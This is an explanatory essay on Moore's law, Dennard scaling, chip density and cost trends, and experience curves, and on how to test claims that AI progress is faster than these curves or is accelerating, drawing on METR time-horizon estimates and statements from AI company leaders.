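# Moore's law, experience curves and whether AI progress follows a faster curve of its own

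## What Moore's law, experience curves and the claim about AI say

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace, about every two years since 1975. An experience curve describes how the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Forecasters use both to estimate how quickly a technology will get cheaper or better. Some people, including the heads of large AI companies, now argue that artificial intelligence follows neither pattern and is on a steeper curve of its own, perhaps one that is still getting steeper. That argument combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

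### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore's original observation, made while he ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was about cost. An integrated circuit holds many components (transistors, resistors, diodes, capacitors) on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same silicon and package serve more of them. But as circuits become more complex, more of them fail in manufacture, and past a certain point the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per circuit at which each one costs least. That number was about ten in 1962, as Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*, and 50 by 1965.

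Moore found that this number, the cheapest level of complexity, was growing at "roughly a factor of two per year". He thought the rate would stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 components by 1975. He drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the growth into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He started from the 65,000-fold increase that annual doubling implies between 1959 and 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines and spacing for about 32, which multiply to 640. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to go on getting larger and lines finer, but designers had nearly run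 out of wasted space, so he allowed cleverness at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. (The 640-fold part alone works out at one doubling about every 21 months, which is close to his figure.) Moore could see the slowdown coming because he had separated the three trends that together produced the straight line on the chart.

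In remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that components were doubling every two years and transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore said. Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100.

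### Experience curves

The experience curve goes back to Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, who published a study of aircraft production costs in 1936. He found that the more aircraft of a type a manufacturer had already built, the less the next one cost. According to MIT News, the general rule, also called Wright's law, is that each percent increase in cumulative production brings a fixed percentage improvement in efficiency. The rule is more often expressed as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, if the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth costs $64.

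Engineers and economists have also generalised Moore's law into the rule that any technology's cost or performance changes by a fixed percentage each year. In the experience curve, costs fall with cumulative production rather than with time. If every factory closed for a year, costs would keep falling at the same rate under the generalised Moore's law but stay the same under the experience curve.

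When production booms, costs on an experience curve fall faster each year even if the learning rate stays constant. Evidence that an AI cost is falling faster each year therefore doesn't show that AI has departed from an experience curve. Showing that would also require measuring production, and it isn't obvious what to count. Models trained, operations performed and words generated are all candidates, and they may grow at different rates.

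### From doubling times to yearly factors

People usually describe AI growth by its doubling time, but doubling times are hard to compare by eye. A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2 to the power 365/*d* in one year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41x | 32x |
| 18 months | 1.59x | about 100x |
| 1 year | 2x | about 1,000x |
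| 7 months | 3.3x | about 145,000x |
| 89 days | about 17x | about 2 trillion x |

Some recent measurements of AI show trends like the one in the bottom row, and the last entry in that row is a good reason not to extend such a trend for very long.

When two growing quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too, so the product grows faster than either one. House's 18-month doubling time for performance is an example. If the number of components doubles every 24 months and performance doubles every 18, then faster transistors must contribute a doubling every six years. Performance still grows at a constant rate. Growth accelerates when the rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

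In AI, gains in training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply in the same way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Doubling both compute and efficiency is equivalent to quadrupling compute with the old methods. Pretraining loss measures the combined result. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The loss is its average error on text held back from training, so a lower loss is better.

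### Four readings of the claim about AI

Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, gave the claim its best-known slogan. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO* reports that, in a conversation with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he called AI progress "easily Moore's law squared". He said Moore's law would give about 100x over a decade, which assumes a doubling every 18 months, while AI was advancing at around 100,000x. The arithmetic is loose, since 100 squared is only 10,000. Growth of 100,000x in a decade is about 3.2x a year, or a doubling every seven months. Huang did not say what would grow 100,000-fold.

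Huang's slogan is about how steep the curve is, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, claims that it has recently become steeper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "now everything is happening faster".

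It helps to pull apart four things that people might mean:

1. Quantities that describe AI grow faster than transistor counts do.
2. AI progress no longer depends on shrinking transistors.
3. The growth rate of AI progress is itself rising.
4. AI is causing that rise, by helping to build its successors.

The most modest of these claims is that AI quantities grow faster than transistor counts. Huang's slogan implies at least this much. The Taiwanese reporter 張 (2025) made the same claim in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, comparing a seven-month doubling in the length of tasks AI can do with Moore's law and finding AI far ahead. If the two quantities are comparable at all, several years of records and a fitted growth rate are enough to test such a claim. The growth rate doesn't have to increase, so a quantity that has doubled every seven months since it was first measured satisfies the claim.

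Huang declared Moore's law dead in September 2022, the same month that Pat Gelsinger, then running Intel, pronounced it "alive and well". Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, takes a middle position on computing in general: transistor shrinking is nearing its end, but three-dimensional chip structures and closer packaging of chips continue to improve computer systems. To test whether AI still depends on transistors, we can split its growth into parts, as Moore did for his own curve in 1975, and measure how much came from better chips, from buying more chips, and from better methods. If better chips supplied only a small part, AI could improve faster than chips for years. But a company that grows by buying more chips still depends on chip prices and its budget.

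It is harder to show that growth is accelerating than to show that it is fast. Doing so requires a single measure, applied in the same way over a long period, with error bars smaller than the change in trend. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, well above the earlier trend line. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, so Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

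METR has since found stronger evidence inside Anthropic. In November 2026 it reported that scores for the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That result depends a good deal on which models are counted and which baseline is used. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. An ordinary pace after a slow period would look like acceleration.

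Amodei holds the last reading, that AI is causing the rise, and METR thinks this is probably right about most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Huang similarly describes a "flywheel" in which AI helps design better computers, which then make better AI. But even people with access to the data disagree. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows a steep acceleration in the company's own pretraining in 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The causes could actually differ between the two companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

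It is hard to say because the answer depends on how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI help. Evidence that AI can do research work bears on this only indirectly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. That is a large gain, but if the researchers were mostly waiting for computers to become free, or for someone to decide what to try next, faster work on such tasks would change the overall pace much less. Better evidence would show whether any acceleration is left to attribute to AI after accounting for the growth of compute and staff. AI could also be doing a great deal of the work without any acceleration, if it were making up for some other source of progress that had run down, as Moore's cleverness did.

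### The problem of units

A shorter doubling time doesn't by itself show that a technology is improving faster, although most comparisons between AI and Moore's law assume it does. The doubling time also depends on how the improvement is measured. By Moore's own figures, the lines on a chip narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Counted as lines per inch, that is a fivefold improvement, or a doubling every six years. But components take up area, so the same change allowed 25 times as many of them per square inch, a doubling every three years. Squaring a quantity always halves its doubling time, so a change of units alone could produce a "Moore's law squared".

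The units used to measure AI progress differ more than inches and square inches do. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several hours on one scale. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a set rate, usually half the time. The measure is ingenious, but it tracks doublings in human working time. Going from one minute to two counts as one doubling, as does going from one week to two, and these may not be equal steps for the model or its users. The choice of tasks also matters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real research work inside OpenAI are shorter than on benchmarks and have grown much more slowly, although both are measured in hours.

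A price in dollars has a different weakness, which is that it can halve without any technical change. Moore was writing about the cost of manufacture, while the price of using an AI model also depends on competition and on how much profit the seller wants. A doubling time doesn't make sense for pretraining loss, because loss falls towards an unknown floor. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger increases in ability as models approach that floor.

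AI progress can look like a plateau or a steep exponential depending on the unit chosen. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Over the same period, the task length rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, by the METR estimates that Lee cites. Loss covers only pretraining, and most of the gain in those years came from what developers did afterwards, such as training models to reason step by step before answering.

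Claims that progress is accelerating are somewhat safer here than claims about how fast it is, because they compare a measure with its own past. Squaring a quantity halves its doubling time but can't turn steady growth into accelerating growth, though other changes of scale can. METR's factor of 1.9 refers to points per year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. It means "twice as fast" only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

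## Transistor density and cost since 1965

For about forty years, until the mid-2000s, chipmakers who fitted more transistors on a chip also got transistors that were faster, used less power and cost less. People came to call all of these improvements Moore's law. The trends have since diverged, so the production record is easier to follow as three series: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed and power use of each transistor, and the cost of making each one.

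Of the trends associated with Moore's law, the growth in transistor count has held up best. The Chip Letter reproduces an Our World in Data chart on which transistor counts for processors between 1970 and 2020 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning that they doubled at a roughly constant rate. Some of this growth came from larger chips as well as smaller transistors. Intel's 8080 processor of the mid-1970s had an area of 20 square millimetres, while Apple's M1 Max has 425, an increase of more than four doublings.

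### Dennard scaling and the end of faster transistors

Smaller transistors don't have to be faster or use less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to get all three at once in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. A transistor is a switch, in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel underneath. Dennard considered what would happen if engineers divided every length in the transistor, and the voltage too, by the same factor κ (kappa). An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the fields inside the transistor would stay the same and it would go on behaving like the larger one. The rest follows in steps:

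1. Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the same silicon.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 1/κ. It has less charge to move at each switch, and it switches κ times as fast.
3. The power it uses is roughly capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency. That comes to 1/κ × 1/κ² × κ, or 1/κ².
4. Power per transistor has fallen by the same factor as area per transistor, so the power per square millimetre hasn't changed.

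With the scaling factor κ at about 1.4, one generation doubled the number of transistors on a chip and made each one 40% faster, without the chip giving off more heat. Engineers never followed the scaling rules exactly. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) points out that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for reasons of system design, and that power densities kept rising even after voltages began to fall again.

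The recipe failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. The amount depends on how its threshold voltage (the gate voltage at which it turns on) compares with the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. In an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Engineers could ignore this while thresholds were high and chips had few transistors. By the early 2000s, leakage accounted for a substantial share of a chip's power, and they had to stop lowering the threshold. The supply voltage stopped falling too, because it has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly.

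With the voltage fixed, power per transistor becomes 1/κ × 1 × κ, which is no reduction. Since there are κ² times as many transistors, the heat per square millimetre doubles in each generation. Even if designers hold the frequency constant, that heat still rises by 40%. Designers therefore stopped raising frequencies. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, by Dennard, Cai and Kumar, describes how Dennard reworked his rules for transistors with a constant supply voltage and a leakage problem. The industry's planning document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, puts the maximum frequency at 5 to 6 gigahertz and gives power as the reason.

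Transistors are still becoming more efficient, but more slowly than before. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's and Apple's most advanced chips, says its latest process, N2, offers either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed than the previous one, Tom's Hardware reports. A generation of ideal Dennard scaling both gave 40% more speed and halved the power per transistor. Since the mid-2000s, designers have used most of their additional transistors for more processing units working side by side. These help only with work that programmers can split into parallel pieces, such as the arithmetic in AI models.

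### Density, node by node

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it after a length, such as 5 nanometres. The names stopped matching any real dimension about two decades ago. According to roadmap figures quoted in The Chip Letter, a "5-nanometre" chip has gates 48 nanometres apart and its finest wires 36 nanometres apart. TSMC claims that going from 5 nanometres to 2 fits about 1.9 times as many transistors into the same area of logic, the circuits that do the computing. If the names were measurements, it would fit 6.25 times as many.

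That figure comes from multiplying the gains that TSMC reports for each step. TSMC's technology pages list the gains for its 3-nanometre process (N3E), including about 1.6 times the logic density of N5, and the newest gains are in the roadmap that TSMC (2026) presented in April. Most of the figures for complete chips come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and Allcom's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*.

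| Step | Volume production of the newer process | Logic density | Density of a mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | about 1.6x | about 1.3x |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | up to 1.2x | 1.15x |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | not given | 1.07–1.10x |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23x | 1.2x |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06x | not given |

The last column is closer to what a buyer gets. TSMC's standard mix is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. If logic became 1.6 times as dense between N5 and N3E and the whole mix only 1.3 times as dense, the other half of the chip became only about 10% denser. Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking, and processors contain a lot of memory.

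N5 entered production about three years before N3E, according to the dates in Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, and so a little over five years before N2. From N5 to N2, logic density grew 1.92-fold, a doubling time of about five and a half years. Density for the mixed chip grew about 1.5-fold, a doubling time of about nine years. Under TSMC's plans, logic density would grow more slowly, by about 1.3-fold from N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029, a doubling time of nine or ten years. These figures are TSMC's own and are hard for outsiders to check. SemiWiki's review of TSMC's conference paper on N2 found that it lacked the technical details such papers usually contain.

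Intel's Pat Gelsinger gave a more generous estimate in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* reports that he conceded that the "golden era" was over and that the industry was "probably doubling effectively closer to every three years". He may have been counting transistors per product, which chipmakers can also increase by using more silicon. TSMC's transistor density has doubled more slowly than that.

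Node counts have become a poor guide to the pace, because TSMC now introduces smaller steps more often. It plans a new process every year for phones and other consumer devices and every two years for AI and other heavy computing. A13 is a simple optical shrink of A14 that reduces every length by about 3% and every area by about 6%. For A16, TSMC instead moves the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for transistors and signals and increases density by 10% at most. This would count as "cleverness" in Moore's 1975 breakdown.

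### The delay of high-NA lithography

Chipmakers need finer printing to keep shrinking features. They use light to project a circuit pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the silicon. The finest line they can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture (NA) of the optics, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The Dutch company ASML makes the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In a single exposure, existing models can print features as small as 13 nanometres and the new high-NA models can reach 8, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. In principle, the new models can fit about 2.6 times as many features into the same area.

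ASML's new high-NA machines cost about $400 million each, twice as much as the current ones, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). ASML expected chipmakers to start using them in mass production in 2027 or 2028, according to Patria.cz's *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé, tvrdí TSMC*. In April 2026, TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said it had no plans to do so through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, called the machines "very, very expensive" and said chipmakers could still get more out of the existing ones. In September, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC would use high-NA machines in volume production from 2030. The two companies also want to double the length of the mask by 2033, because the new optics print only half the usual field per exposure, so makers of large chips have to stitch two exposures together.

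Intel already prints some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors with high-NA machines, as Cutress (2026) reported in July in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. Intel can also print those layers with the older machines, so the change hasn't yet made the chips any denser. But because the finer printing works, physical limits are unlikely to explain TSMC's delay. TSMC judged for several years that the finer printing wasn't worth the price.

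Paolo Gargini, who chairs the roadmap, had predicted that lithography would reach its limit around 2029, but the roadmap's 2023 summary forecast that features would keep shrinking for at least another ten years. TSMC's plan to start using high-NA machines in 2030 fits the later forecast better. The steps in TSMC's schedule are small, however, so shrinking could easily continue for a decade without returning to its old pace.

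### Whether transistors still get cheaper

The evidence is at its worst on cost, though the arithmetic is simple. A chipmaker pays to process a whole wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips, so the cost of one transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If the yield (the share of chips that work) stays the same, then from one node to the next:

cost per transistor changes by a factor of (growth in wafer cost) ÷ (growth in density)

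When density doubled with every node, the cost per transistor could fall even if wafers became much more expensive. In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson recalls that Moore thought in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. With a 30% rise and doubled density, each transistor would still have cost 35% less (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65).

Hutcheson then supposes that density grows by only 7%, the bottom of TSMC's range for A16, while wafer cost rises by 8.2%. The cost per transistor rises by about 1.1% (1.082 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1.011). The 8.2% is two years of general inflation at 4%, not a measured increase in wafer cost. If wafer prices rise only as fast as other prices, wafers cost the same in real terms and each transistor becomes about 6.5% cheaper. Hutcheson considers 8.2% optimistic because newer processes are also more complex, and he is surely right.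 Still, the calculation mainly shows that a small rise in wafer cost can now cancel the savings from higher density, and for a mixed chip moving from N3E to N2, a 15% rise is enough.

Chipmakers don't usually publish wafer costs, so most of the debate about whether they rose by more than that relies on consultants' models. The most detailed is in Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026). He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. In his account, the cost was nearly flat for years, fell slightly up to N3E, and began to rise at N2. He is more confident in the direction of this trend than in the exact costs.

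The level can be checked roughly against his other figures. By TSMC's numbers, a mixed chip on A16 is about 1.6 times as dense as one on N5, so a given area of working silicon would have to cost about 3.3 times as much for the cost per transistor to double. Bajarin puts the cost of building a factory for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and $28–30 billion for N2 and A16, which is less than a doubling. Poor yields could account for some of the remaining increase, since very large chips have poor yields on a new process, though yields usually improve as the process matures. Pricing could also contribute. His model includes wafer prices, which include TSMC's profit, and a manufacturer with little competition and a long queue of AI customers can charge more even if its costs stay the same. The rise is therefore plausible, but its size may partly reflect when he measured it and the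 kind of chip.

Another consultancy, International Business Strategies, dates the turn much earlier. Its figures, reproduced in Asterisk, show that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 at the 28-nanometre node and had returned to its 2005 level by 3 nanometres. Bajarin's curve was still falling slightly at that point. The two models place the start of the rise in costs more than a decade apart, which is a good reason not to rely on either for the date, but both show that the steep decline ended long ago.

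TSMC's choice of process also suggests that higher density no longer reliably lowers costs. The company made N3E its main 3-nanometre process although the first version, N3, was slightly denser, and Byrne infers from the company's statements that N3E is cheaper. Larger wafers also used to lower costs. Their diameter grew from three quarters of an inch to 300 millimetres, which multiplied their area about 250 times. One of Moore's projections, when extrapolated, implied a wafer 57 inches across, but the industry stayed at 300 millimetres.

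People who insist that Moore's law is alive are mostly talking about density rather than cost. *Is Moore's law dead?*, by the Belgian research centre imec, argues that better lithography, new transistor designs and stacked layers can keep raising density, but grants that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper. Gelsinger, who left Intel and became an investor, denied in November 2026 that shrinking had reached its physical limits, as ITHome (2026) reports. He said that a revival depends on breakthroughs in optics, power delivery, cooling, materials and packaging. He has a financial interest in such a revival because he backs xLight, a lithography start-up that wants to get below EUV's 13.5-nanometre wavelength. He may well be right about the physics, but neither he nor imec offers evidence that the cost per transistor will fall again.

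Customers keep moving to new nodes anyway, because they value the power savings and need the performance. Bajarin thinks AI is the first market rich enough to pay for smaller transistors even though shrinking them no longer lowers costs, and that without AI, progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically.

### What it took to keep the doubling going

The steady growth shown on the chart has also required more and more research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of research productivity across the economy. They compared the growth rate of transistor density with the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between the early 1970s and 2014, density kept doubling about every two years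 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a decline of about 7% a year.

Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity in terms of percentage growth, which is the right measure for Moore's law because the law is a claim about percentage growth. Measured by the number of transistors added, research productivity soared, since doubling a billion transistors adds far more of them than doubling a thousand. Their series ends before the worst of the slowdown. At a doubling time of five and a half years, logic density grows at a little over a third of its old rate, so research productivity must have fallen much further unless companies cut their research by the same proportion, and there is no sign that they did.

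The industry may have added researchers at just the rate needed to keep Moore's law on trend because it treated the trend as a plan. The Chip Letter describes the law as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Because everyone knew the expected pace, toolmakers could have equipment ready for a node that didn't exist yet, and chip designers could plan products for it. The industry turned the schedule into formal roadmaps. A faster pace risked technical failure, and a slower one risked giving customers too little reason to buy, which would have left the industry short of money for the next round of investment.

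The industry's roadmap explains much of why progress was so regular, but not why chipmakers could keep to it for so long. Planning worked when more money and engineers could solve the problem, but it couldn't reduce thermal voltage, so gains in clock speed slowed after 2004 even though chipmakers wanted them as much as before.

Moore worried that money would be the constraint. The Chip Letter also gives his rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 1995 he noted that semiconductors had made up 0.1% of the world economy in 1986, and that on the same trend they would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He was sure that growth would level off before then, and it did. The Chip Letter estimates that chipmakers' revenue was about 0.25% of the world economy in 2023. Factory costs also rose more slowly than his rule predicted. Gelsinger said in 2023 that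 the cost of a modern plant had gone from about $10 billion to about $20 billion in seven or eight years. An exponential trend that needs exponentially growing effort, in AI as in chips, depends on someone being willing to pay for it.

### More silicon in each product

As transistors shrink more slowly, manufacturers are adding more of them by putting more silicon into each product. A lithography machine can expose only a certain area at once, called a reticle, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. To exceed this limit, designers build a processor from several smaller chips, called chiplets, connected inside one package. TSMC now makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, enough for about ten large computing chips and twenty stacks of memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, by comparison, has two computing chips and eight stacks. If TSMC keeps to its schedule,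 the area of its largest packages will have doubled about every 18 months.

Gelsinger's 2023 targets rely on the same approach. The biggest package then held around 100 billion transistors, and he said Intel could reach a trillion by 2030. That would be a doubling every 2.1 years, almost exactly Moore's pace, while density doubles every five to nine years. This growth falls under larger chips in Moore's 1975 breakdown. Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions.

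Manufacturers can also stack chips. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 chips in 2029, and Gargini has said that once lithography reaches its limit, stacking is the only way left to raise density. Memory makers stack routinely, and Asterisk cites a Samsung forecast of 1,000 layers in flash memory by 2030. Stacking processors is harder because they give off much more heat. Two layers of working transistors on the same footprint produce twice the heat per square millimetre unless each transistor uses half the power, so the failure of Dennard scaling becomes a problem again.

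Moore's law still roughly holds for the number of transistors in a finished product, as long as a package of several chips counts as one. Density and power per transistor are still improving, but much more slowly than they used to, and clock speeds stopped rising about twenty years ago. The cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge, though the evidence comes mostly from consultants who disagree about when. Packaging doesn't lower that cost, because it adds transistors by using more silicon. At TSMC's recent rate of density improvement, doubling the transistors in a product within two years takes about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much silicon.

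## Experience curves: the formula and its tests across technologies

For most of the chip's history, two rules describe the falling cost of a transistor almost equally well. In the exponential-in-time model, the cost fell by about 39% a year, while in an experience curve it fell by about 44% each time the total number of transistors ever made doubled. Both rules fit because output grew at a fairly steady rate. They give different forecasts only when output growth speeds up or slows down, and it is hard to tell from the record which one describes a cause.

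### The formula

An experience curve has this form:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q⁻ᵇ

Q is cumulative production, C(Q) is the unit cost once producers have made Q units, and C₁ is the cost of the first unit. The exponent b determines how quickly cost falls as production grows. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ at any point on the curve, so the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −b.

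With a learning rate of 20%, 2⁻ᵇ equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If cumulative output doubles once a year, the cost falls by 20% a year. If it doubles every three months, the cost falls by 20% four times a year, which leaves 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the original cost. The yearly fall is then 59%, nearly three times as large, with the same learning rate.

Engineers also use the formula for products that nobody has made yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants, to estimate how much less later plants would cost than the first. Because there is no production record to fit, engineers must assume a learning rate, and the framework treats it as one of the uncertainties in the estimate.

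### Why the two models usually agree

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that an experience curve turns into the exponential-in-time model when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by the learning rate every two years, which is an exponential decline. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r a year, the logarithm of the cost falls by b × r a year.

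The same reasoning works backwards. If costs fall at a constant rate of m a year for reasons unrelated to production, and cumulative production grows at a constant rate of r a year, then plotting cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with b = m/r. The chart alone would look like an experience curve, even though producing more did nothing to lower costs.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) checked how closely Sahal's result holds for 51 products and technologies. The table gives some of their estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages. If cumulative production had grown at a constant rate, the last two columns would be identical.

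| Product | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost implied by these two | Measured yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 84% | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
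| Primary aluminium | 10% | 13% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 83% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

A learning rate alone doesn't show how quickly a technology is improving. Milk has by far the highest learning rate in the table and nearly the slowest progress. (Its last column measures performance rather than cost.) Cumulative milk production takes about a century to double, so even a 2% improvement each year adds up to a large gain per doubling. Wind turbines, by contrast, have a low learning rate and fast-growing output.

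The fitted learning rate also depends on how much was produced before the records begin. Lafond and colleagues estimated this by dividing output in the first recorded year by its growth rate. If output grows by 10% a year, this adds ten times the first year's output to the total, and if it grows by 1% a year, a hundred times. A larger starting total means fewer doublings later, which raises the fitted learning rate. Early studies, many of them about aircraft, had suggested that 20% was typical of most products, but Lafond and colleagues think this was almost certainly because of the products people happened to study.

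The two models part when the growth of production changes. Take a product that costs $100, has a learning rate of 20%, and has so far doubled its cumulative production every year. The exponential-in-time model forecasts a cost of $80 after one year and $33 after five, whatever happens to production. The experience curve gives these costs instead:

| What happens to production | Cost after one year | Cost after five years |
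|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps doubling every year | $80 | $33 |
| It begins to double every six months | $64 | $11 |
| Yearly output stays at its latest level | $88 | $67 |
| Production stops | $100 | $100 |

Costs fall a good deal more slowly even if producers just hold yearly output steady, because each doubling of cumulative output then takes twice as long as the last. If the cumulative total equals two years of output, the next doubling takes two years, and the following two take four and eight.

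In practice production rarely changes so sharply, and cumulative production changes even less sharply, because one year's boom or slump makes only a small difference to a running total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for how much of the fluctuation in output growth carries over to the growth of cumulative production. If output grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of output. Cumulative production therefore looks very much like a smooth exponential in time, which makes it hard to distinguish the two models using ordinary records.

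### Forecasts made from past data only

A formula that fits known data can still forecast badly, so Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested formulas by hindcasting in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every year in a record, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what had happened.

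"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tests six formulas for how a technology's cost changes. The first is Moore's law, used here to mean that cost changes exponentially with time. The second is the experience curve, and the third is the same curve with a one-year lag. In the other three, cost depends on the current year's output alone, on both current and cumulative output, or on both cumulative output and time.

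The experience curve forecast best, but the exponential-in-time model came close, and its disadvantage at long range was on the border of statistical significance. The formula with current output alone, which describes pure economies of scale, did worse at short range. This suggests that past production matters beyond the current scale of production. The formula wasn't much worse, though, so economies of scale probably account for a fair part of what people call learning. The formula that combined cumulative output with time fitted the known data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

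Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The best forecasts were for products that changed slowly, such as beer, sodium and refined cane sugar.

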